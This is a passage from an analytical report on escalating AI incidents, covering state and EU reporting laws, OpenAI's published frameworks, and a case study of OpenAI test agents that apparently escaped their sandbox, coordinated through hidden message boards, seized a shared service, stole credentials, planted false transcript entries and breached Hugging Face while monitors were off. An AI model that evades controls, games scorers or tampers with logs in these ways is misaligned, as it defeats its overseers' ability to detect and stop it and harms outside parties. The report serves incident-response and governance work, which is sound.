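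At 13:40 the cloud company's records arrive and show no outside connection. The lead sends everyone else home. An executive who took no part in the response checks the records, agrees at 15:00 that the incident can close, and asks the lead to find a faster way to get those records on a Sunday.

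## What the law requires and what AI developers have published

A developer chooses most of the deadlines in its severity scheme, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have set some by law. A chief executive who first hears of an incident on the fourth day may already have missed a legal deadline.

### What developers must report

The three state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

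New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
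- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

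The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same four kinds. Both states followed California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025.

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of what people use them for. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for meeting that requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

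*Incident reporting duties, simplified.*

| Law | Applies from | What to report | To whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has |
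| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Critical safety incident | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Becoming aware of the incident |
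| EU code of practice, under Article 55 | August 2025 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

All three states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

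Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In the text from the Council of the EU, the postponement covers three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its duty to report has formally applied since August 2026. The duty probably has little practical effect yet, though, because one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

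The amendments also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, which is simpler than dealing with a separate authority in each country.

### What the state laws leave out

Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. In the 40-gigabyte case, a thief could have taken the entire model and the company would probably have owed no report to any of the three states. Under the EU code, it would have had five days. The agent that logged in to a contractor's server hurt nobody either, so the states would probably hear about it only if the agent had also deceived its developer. (The words "a single incident" also exclude much of the harm that builds up gradually.)

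The second kind of incident could cover any harm that results from one of the listed dangers, or only harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If a model carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and did $3 million of damage, the developer would have to report it under the first reading but not the second. A company's lawyers should choose a reading before an incident, when nobody has a stake in the answer.

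Deception is the only one of the four that requires no actual harm, but staff can't apply it in minutes because they would have to decide whether the model was deceptive and whether its behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. It is better to let responders use observable signs, such as a deleted log or a command missing from the agent's own report, and have a lawyer and a specialist decide later whether the incident meets the legal definition.

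A developer that copied the statutory definitions into its incident plan would therefore escalate too little, and often too late.

### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, doesn't define "discovering", so a company might argue that it hadn't discovered the incident until its lawyers finished their analysis. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the 72-hour period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if nobody has reached a formal conclusion. WHO's notification rule lacks this safeguard, so a slow assessment can delay the deadline.

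The reporting sections don't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A cautious company should assume that the on-call responder's knowledge counts, and measure the reporting deadline from when the alert appears.

Under the wording in Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the 15 days can also run from when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A developer with high-risk products should therefore require deployers by contract to phone quickly, and give them a number that somebody answers at night.

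### Working back from 72 hours

Suppose that at 18:00 on a Friday in 2027, an alert shows that an AI agent doing routine coding work inside a company has deleted entries from a monitoring log. The entries recorded commands that switched off part of the monitor. Nobody was testing the agent for deception. The legal deadline for reporting the incident in New York and Illinois may therefore be 18:00 on Monday.

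The company plans to file at noon on Monday, leaving six hours to spare in case a reporting website fails or someone finds an error. The chief executive, who has the authority to notify a regulator, needs two hours to read the report and ask questions. The lawyer needs Sunday to write it and check each statement against the logs. The lawyer and the safety lead must therefore decide by Saturday evening whether the facts support a reasonable belief. They need to start gathering evidence on Friday night to have a useful amount by then.

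*Illustration only: an internal timetable for a 72-hour legal limit.*

| Time | Hours left | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | 72 | The alert appears and the company starts counting |
| Friday 18:15 | 71¾ | The responder phones the safety lead, who calls a lawyer |
| Friday 22:00 | 68 | The head of legal says which deadlines may have started; the safety lead says whether anyone is in danger |
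| Saturday 18:00 | 48 | The lawyer and safety lead decide whether there is a reasonable belief, and write down why |
| Sunday 18:00 | 24 | The lawyer finishes the report |
| Monday 10:00 | 8 | The chief executive, or a deputy, receives it for approval |
| Monday 12:00 | 6 | The company files |
| Monday 18:00 | 0 | The legal limit passes |

If the responder had left a note for the Monday shift and someone had read it at 09:00, the company would have had nine hours to do all of this. The first legal answer is due after four hours, although the law allows 72. The limit for imminent danger is 24 hours, so the question about danger can't wait until Saturday.

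On Saturday the lawyer and the safety lead may find that an engineer's clean-up script deleted the entries. In that case, the company files nothing and keeps the written reasons, and the check has taken up part of two people's weekend.

In a short report to the state, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief plain description, and can amend the report later. All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. Executives therefore have less reason to delay a report until they are certain. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report.

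Under the EU code, companies report more, but in stages. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response and any recommendation to the authorities. The company notes any of this information that is missing, then sends updates every four weeks. The analysis of root causes, and any related pattern of near misses, can wait for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This extra time largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about rushed explanations.

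Illinois also requires large developers to have a channel for safety staff to report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly updates could help with a problem that has been growing for months, but they are far too slow for an incident.

### What OpenAI has published about escalation

All three states require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle this, while Illinois requires them to describe only how they approach it. Neither law mentions escalation triggers, severity levels or drills.

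OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as both its framework for California and its public summary for the EU code. Two of its pages cover incidents and refer to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI has not published, and to a separate cybersecurity plan.

*Incident escalation in OpenAI's public framework.*

| Element | What the framework includes | What it leaves out |
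|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Where alerts may come from: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press | Any condition that obliges staff to escalate |
| Severity levels | A statement that the unpublished plan has a procedure for determining severity | How many levels there are and what each permits |
| Decision-makers | Response teams and "appropriate internal teams" | Who may stop a run, withdraw a model or warn an outsider |
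| Deadlines | A commitment to meet legal reporting deadlines | Any internal deadline |
| Drills | Simulated attacks on OpenAI's security controls | Any rehearsal of the incident plan |

The unpublished plan may well contain everything in the right-hand column. OpenAI describes its definitions as "optimized for operational decision-making", which is what a responder needs, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

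The framework is more specific about who may change it than about who acts in an incident. It names seven roles or groups that may propose an update, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness. It sends material updates to a safety committee of the board but doesn't require anyone to tell that committee about an incident. OpenAI says only that it "may" hold a retrospective after an incident, which is a weak commitment because a review is the main chance to find a trigger that didn't work.

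### Capability thresholds and incident triggers

The framework gives far more detail on capability thresholds than on incident triggers. Capability thresholds define what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards, and incident triggers determine whom staff must call when an incident happens.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

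In July 2026, after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, several safety advocates argued that OpenAI's models had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. Nolan (2026) covered the dispute for Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*. A model can cross this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them, without human help. It can also do so by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy was to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

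Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading of the policy. But Johnson noted that the policy refers to attacks "of all severity levels", and those on Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

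The critics have a good case, especially on the second route, which doesn't depend on the phrase about severity. But nobody needed to settle the question to respond to a model under test breaking into another company's systems. A trigger for any connection to an unapproved address would have required a phone call whether the model was High, Critical or neither.

The thresholds are also poor triggers because a weak model can cause an incident. If an engineer leaves a password that gives broad access where an agent can find it, the agent needs little skill to do damage. A model can also show Critical abilities in a well-run test without anything going wrong.

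Nolan also describes a dispute from February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High for hacking. Safety experts said OpenAI had left out required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in internal use. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had not shown this ability. Two companies could reasonably read such a condition differently and have weeks to argue about it, but someone responding to an incident doesn't have that time.

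After an incident, a developer should still check the model against its thresholds again. OpenAI's 2026 framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for its risk assessments. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. A developer could make that a rule. If a model's behavior in an incident resembled the description of a threshold, the safety group would have seven days to decide whether the model had crossed it, and the company would assume that it had until then.

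Under such a rule, OpenAI would have paused development of the models in July while it worked out what "all severity levels" meant. But a pause could cost a great deal, so staff might understate incidents to avoid one. The group should therefore use the logs as well as the incident team's summary.

### Whether to publish the plan

People outside OpenAI could argue about the Critical threshold because OpenAI had published it, but they could not check whether staff had followed the company's escalation triggers or whether the right executive was told in time. Publishing an escalation plan makes this scrutiny possible and lets other developers adopt the good parts, as nuclear plants do with NEI's model triggers.

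Developers have sound reasons not to publish some of this information. A thief who knew about the 10-gigabyte trigger would send nine gigabytes to avoid it. Developers also train models on public text, so a future model could learn which logs its developer checks and how large a gap in them goes unnoticed.

The law gives developers another, less admirable reason to keep their published triggers vague. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with its own framework. Publishing "we phone the chief executive within an hour" is therefore riskier than publishing "we escalate as appropriate", which a company can hardly violate. The fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity probably worries lawyers more. The state laws also require a developer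 to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which makes it awkward to include a list of triggers that staff ought to revise after every incident.

A sensible compromise is to publish the severity levels, which roles can make each decision, the internal deadlines and the frequency of drills, but keep numerical thresholds and the names of logs private. An intruder gains little from knowing that the security lead has an hour to reach the chief executive. The state laws allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

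An independent auditor could then check the part kept private. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry them out. An auditor could reasonably ask to see the incident plan and the records of a few real escalations.

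OpenAI promised in September 2026 to set standards for publicly disclosing misalignment incidents. These could cover much of what the state laws leave out, since those laws keep reports confidential and exclude most misbehaviour that injures nobody. The standards would need a trigger that doesn't depend on harm and a deadline that runs from the first alert.

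## Failures that fit no category: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour in May, June and early July. The longest halt after any of these warnings lasted about two days.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates each warning and describes how staff responded. Someone at the company saw most of the important facts in time, so the case is a good test of whether triggers and information requirements would have helped.

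### The signals and the decisions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards off to find out the most a model can do.

*The sequence in 2026, simplified from OpenAI's technical report.*

| Date | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanged messages with other agents, and there was internet access that the rules did not allow | An internal team | Not stated |
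| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning in the research environment | On-call responders | As part of a hacking test; they advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared service | Responders and the leaders in charge of incidents | As a security incident; they repaired and rebuilt the service |
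| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The same people, presumably | As a problem they had fixed |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Staff who contacted Hugging Face the next day | As a risk to OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led staff to shut the tests down | Responders | As unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face |
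| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and the two companies confirmed the link | Responders, then executives | As a company-wide emergency |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Everyone | As a security incident |

The messages began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team that noticed this kind of activity two weeks later, or say whether the team told anyone. Leaders therefore didn't know what the team had seen.

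The responders on 27 June traced the alert to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. They advised letting the run continue. The report gives no reason for this advice, but tracing the alert to a hacking test probably reassured them, since such a test is supposed to produce hacking. No leader had a chance to disagree, and the agents kept using their control of the service until it failed on 4 July.

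On 5 July the leaders in charge of incidents knew that agents had broken into the service. But OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". At least two groups of staff had already seen the board. Rebuilding the service also erased the board, which left less evidence to notice.

This gap mattered most on 7 July. Someone who knew only about the break-in could reasonably think a repaired service was safe to use again. If they also knew about May and June, they would have seen that agents had been getting around limits for about two months, and might have expected them to look for another way out. The agents found one shortly after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by the afternoon.

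Nobody at OpenAI noticed for the next eleven days. According to OpenAI's summary of the report, the company had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of a research cluster. The responders didn't yet know what was happening, which is a good reason to stop a test before investigating.

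### Whether a category was missing

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident. The company's labels partly support this. OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in under a headline about a "security incident". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated since July, OpenAI says it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and later as a result of misaligned behaviour.

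Each team could plausibly have thought the problem belonged to another. Security staff look for intruders, but the company's own software was doing a task the company had set. Safety staff mostly watch how customers use released models, and the model mainly responsible had no customers. Researchers who study models' goals would have understood the notes best, but they don't usually answer network alerts at night.

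However, OpenAI did have a suitable category on paper. Its Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month as the first signals, covers "loss of control", which includes a model evading its developer's controls. An agent that reaches the internet from an environment meant to prevent this is evading those controls. But the framework is about severe harm, and a responder looking at a network scan may not have thought of it.

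Because OpenAI has separate plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, how the first team labels an incident can determine which questions people ask. Security staff opened the incident on 5 July and did good security work. They closed the known routes, withdrew passwords and told the supplier about the flaw.

Some security specialists deny that this was a new kind of event. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it an operational security failure. Engineers have known for decades that isolated environments fail, so they add further layers of defence and monitoring. OpenAI instead gave every agent access to a shared component connected to the network.

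Horatau is right about the design, and ordinary security practice could also have led to a better decision on 7 July. After closing one hole, security teams expect a determined attacker to come back. OpenAI's responders seem to have thought of the agents as a test that had gone wrong, so a repair looked sufficient.

Adding categories can't prevent every such misunderstanding, because the next failure may not fit the new ones either. It is safer to let staff escalate before anyone has chosen a category, and to bring in people from both security and alignment whenever a model has crossed a boundary.

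### Which triggers would have fired

If OpenAI had adopted the six written triggers below at the start of April, the agents' behaviour would first have met each one on the date shown. Some of them resemble the rewritten triggers given earlier.

*Illustration only: the dates come from OpenAI's report where it gives them, and the other entries are judgements.*

| Trigger | First met | Likely to occur to someone in April? | Harmless events it would also catch |
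|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to cheat on its task | Probably before May | Yes | Thousands |
| Agents in separate runs exchange messages | 12–13 May | Doubtful | Files that agents leave as notes for themselves |
| An agent uses a password that is not on its run's list | 13 May | Yes | Many in hacking tests, where finding passwords may be part of the task |
| A run without internet permission reaches an outside address | 26 May | Yes | Faulty settings and out-of-date permissions |
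| An agent gains administrator control of a system that is not part of its test | 26 June | Yes | Very few |
| After 15 minutes, the responder cannot name a cause and point to a record of it | Not met on 27 June | Yes | Ordinary faults with obscure causes |

The trigger for cheating would have fired first but been the least useful. OpenAI's report describes cheating as a long-standing problem in all of today's most advanced language models.

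*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If one in ten of 20,000 agents tried to cheat, a hypothetical rate, there would be 2,000 alerts. Most would concern an agent looking up an answer, which is a problem for test designers but seldom for executives.

In principle, a trigger for outside connections would have done much better, because it would have required the team that noticed the internet access in May to phone someone. The number of false alarms is harder to estimate. OpenAI's rules on internet access varied between runs, so a single list of approved addresses would have flagged a lot of permitted traffic. With a separate list for each run, most false alarms would come from mistakes in the list, which take minutes to check.

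But software might have missed these connections because they passed through a service that had permission to use the internet. A filter that monitored only the test environment could have recorded nothing wrong. A developer should therefore also monitor the services that its agents share.

The 15-minute trigger would have failed on 27 June because of a flaw in its wording. The responders had found a cause, ExploitGym, and had records to support it, but they had not established that anyone had permitted the activity. A better version would require the responder to name a cause and show that the activity was within the limits of the test.

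#### Whether an earlier alarm would have prevented the break-in

If the responders had stopped the run on 27 June, the company might have repaired the service and restarted the tests a week sooner. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems belonged to later runs and used a different way out. Stopping earlier would have helped only if it had also changed how leaders decided to restart.

The trigger for administrator control could have done that. It is narrow, there are few innocent explanations for meeting it, and by 5 July staff had clear evidence that the agents had met it. Under the invented four-level scheme, a model that gains control of a system outside its test would belong at the Executive level, and the head of research would decide about restarting. One of that person's information requirements is whether the company would notice the same behaviour in other runs. On 7 July it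 would not have, because the monitors weren't running on these tests.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

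Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a test. But the replay probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. The result also doesn't show how often the monitor would wake people for no reason.

### Reading the warnings in hindsight

Readers of the table of signals know how the incident ended, but the responders on 27 June saw one alert among many. OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts its staff examined between May and July without finding a problem. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the responders ignored a rare warning or handled a common one in the usual way.

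They may also have had too much to read. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account in which four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures said that many tests ran at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged in less than a week.

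The trigger for messages between separate runs most clearly depends on hindsight. It would have fired almost two months before the break-in, but few people would have thought of it in April. OpenAI now plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents among its triggers, which is sensible, but the next unexpected failure may still match none of them.

Companies can write other triggers without hindsight. According to The Decoder, an unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. A company with that history has enough experience to write a trigger for the next escape.

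OpenAI is inconsistent about whether staff should have responded earlier. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for 5 July, when staff had found an administrator-level break-in by the company's own agents. It is less clearly fair to the people on call on 27 June, who may have had no rule requiring them to do anything else.

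### What nuclear plants changed after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators once had a similar problem with failures they couldn't identify. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

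Another gauge seemed to show that the cooling system held too much water. The operators had learned in training not to overfill it, so they cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before someone from the incoming shift thought of closing a backup valve. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

Emergency procedures at the time mostly required operators to work out which accident they were having, then follow the instructions for it. If they got the diagnosis wrong, they could carefully follow the wrong instructions for hours. Yet they could have seen that something was wrong with the cooling itself, because their temperature and pressure readings together showed that water in the reactor was boiling, whatever the reason.

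After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures. The new procedures are *symptom-based*, meaning that operators respond to what the instruments show and protect a few *critical safety functions*, such as cooling the core, even if nobody knows what has failed. They determine what operators do to the reactor and are separate from the emergency classes described earlier, which determine whom the plant must warn.

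At plants with Westinghouse reactors, staff check six functions in a fixed order. They check whether the nuclear reaction is under control, whether the core is cool enough and whether its heat can be removed, then the strength of the reactor vessel, the condition of the containment building and the amount of water in the system. For each function, a few yes-or-no questions lead to a colour. If the colour is red, operators leave the procedure they are following and restore that function first.

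Westinghouse operators still try to identify the accident, because the best way to recover from a broken steam pipe is different from that for a leaking tube. The function checks continue in the meantime and protect the plant if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Three checks for an AI system

An AI developer could adopt the same idea by having responders check whether the system is inside its boundary, whether staff can stop it, and whether the logs are reliable. They would do this at the start of every incident involving a model, and again before any restart.

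*Illustration only: critical functions for an AI system, applied to the incident.*

| Question | How to check | If the answer is no or unknown | What the answer would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff stop it? | Stop a run and confirm that no copy is still working | Cut the whole cluster off from the network | On 23 July staff reported every run of the model family shut down; they found one more version on 29 July |
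| Is it inside its boundary? | Read network and login records from the systems around it | Stop the run and isolate whatever it has reached | On 27 June, no: agents were using a shared service to reach other systems |
| Are the logs reliable? | Compare them with a record that the system cannot alter | Treat the other two answers as unknown | On 19 July, doubtful: agents had obtained keys belonging to the monitoring tool |

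The responders on 27 June already knew enough to answer the question about the boundary. They would then have stopped the run without first deciding whether the incident was a security breach, a flawed test or a misaligned model.

Even after weeks of investigation, accounts differed on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly attacked to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many agents had already found a way to produce the answers. The difference matters for training the next model, but a responder didn't need to resolve it to stop the test.

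The checks would have been most useful on 7 July. To approve a restart, the head of research would have wanted evidence that agents had no route to the internet, from someone who had looked for one. OpenAI had evidence only that it had closed the routes it knew about.

#### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a reactor, which doesn't tamper with its instruments, the agents in this incident tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, although these seemed to be experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile, and a developer should resolve such a discrepancy before relying on its logs in an emergency.

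Engineers also know roughly which conditions keep a reactor safe, because the physics is well understood, but nobody has a comparable list for AI. The three questions suit agents that act where they shouldn't, and they miss most harm from ordinary use. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may be inside its boundary, easy to stop and fully logged.

An AI system's boundary is also harder to define than a containment building's, because engineers change permissions and shared services every week. Responders can check the boundary only if someone keeps an up-to-date record of what each run is allowed to access.

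A reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, so they must cool it for days. AI developers have an easier job in this respect, because a stopped test usually does no further harm unless the model has left programs running elsewhere. The agents in this incident had left some on Hugging Face's servers, so stopping the run would not necessarily have stopped the harm.

Nuclear operators also practise their procedures on full-scale simulators. A responder who first sees the three questions during a real incident is likely to fall back on whatever explanation comes to mind.

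### What OpenAI says it will change

OpenAI plans to add a *misalignment escalation and response protocol* to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol is to have four parts:

- Triggers for each level of severity, covering attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaches of other organisations' security.
- A procedure for passing on concerns, whether a monitor or an employee raises them.
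- A list of the teams that must join the response.
- Decision rights for pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart.

These measures match the gaps in the history fairly well. The procedure for employees' concerns addresses the gap in May, the triggers address the one on 27 June, and a named person who approves restarts addresses the one on 7 July. In August OpenAI was still developing the triggers, so outsiders can't yet judge whether a tired responder could apply them.

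The company has been more specific about time limits. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are allowed to end the experiment, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

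This rule assigns the burden of proof correctly. Assuming that the alert counted as severe and paged someone at once, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 on 19 July, before the agents read the stored passwords and keys at 14:43.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, though, because "false positive" is ambiguous. The responders could have called the alert false because a test explained it, or real because the scanning had happened. OpenAI should define a false positive as an alert for which staff have confirmed that no boundary was crossed. For tests like these, where an interruption does little harm, the responder could also pause the test first and use the 30 minutes afterwards.

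OpenAI also paused some advanced work that could run code or use the internet, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. These steps disrupted OpenAI's work far more than stopping ExploitGym in June would have.

### What critics say, and what outsiders could check

Several critics think the problem was more basic than escalation. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI left a model without many of its safeguards or any human monitoring for days, and calls this "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure". thezvi also gives the company some credit for disclosing the incident quickly once it knew.

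*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents, and that the trends in training were "not that hidden". OpenAI's charts show agents probing their surroundings more often as training went on. The models also wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI found the trend by searching old records after the incident, so in the spring people could have seen it only if they had thought to measure it.

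The critics are right about monitoring, and this limits what a better escalation scheme could have achieved, because from 8 to 19 July there was no alert to escalate. But staff did see the evidence in May, June and early July, and more monitoring would not have helped them decide what to do with it.

Nolan connects the incident with the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued in its defence that the model had not shown it could work alone for long periods. The models in July reportedly worked alone for days.

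Outsiders have had little chance to examine the decisions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned changes were out of scope.

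The three investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators caught some errors and expected that others remained. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

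Their work is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't cover who saw the messages in May, why the responders advised against stopping on 27 June, or what leaders knew when tests resumed. The public has only OpenAI's account of these. An independent review of those three questions would need interviews and internal messages more than transcripts, and could probably be much quicker.

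### News since August

Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. In September a model in training reached the live internet, according to Business Today. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led to a shutdown came eleven days after the agents reached the internet. The improvement is large, but this is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish, and the training run continued while the team investigated.

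By November OpenAI had also changed the conditions in which it trains models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it monitors all internal use of them that involves tools. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its internal safety group may review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

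A blanket ban on live internet access makes escalation easier. When some runs have permission and others don't, a responder has to look up the rules for each one. If no training run may reach the internet, any outside connection is enough to justify escalating.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's review of past activity kept finding more cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news report from September, describes agents that got around access controls or used exposed passwords. Other agents had posted material on outside websites that the sites' owners might have to clean up. OpenAI calls this "agent spam" and says it falls outside traditional security categories.

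A stray post on a website would not justify waking a chief executive, and the site's owner may delete it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI is notifying the organisations in stages, starting with those whose security or services its models may have affected. It had notified dozens by late September, when the review was still under way.

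## Harm that builds up across many small events

Small harms, such as a stray post on a website, can add up to something serious. A chatbot may agree too readily with thousands of people who are losing touch with reality, and none of those conversations will look like an emergency to the person on call.

A *standing condition* is continuing harm spread over many people, with no clear start, end or single event. Ordinary escalation triggers work badly for it. Suppose a rule tells staff to escalate whenever a chatbot has encouraged a user's delusions. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, this happens every day, so people stop responding to the rule. A rule that requires one grave event, such as a death that a court blames on the chatbot, may never fire. Leaders need to know whether the harm is getting worse and decide whether they are willing to accept its present level.

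### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, met this problem while studying when governments should bring an AI incident to other countries. They reviewed laws and the incident rules of other industries, then reduced 27 candidate features to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

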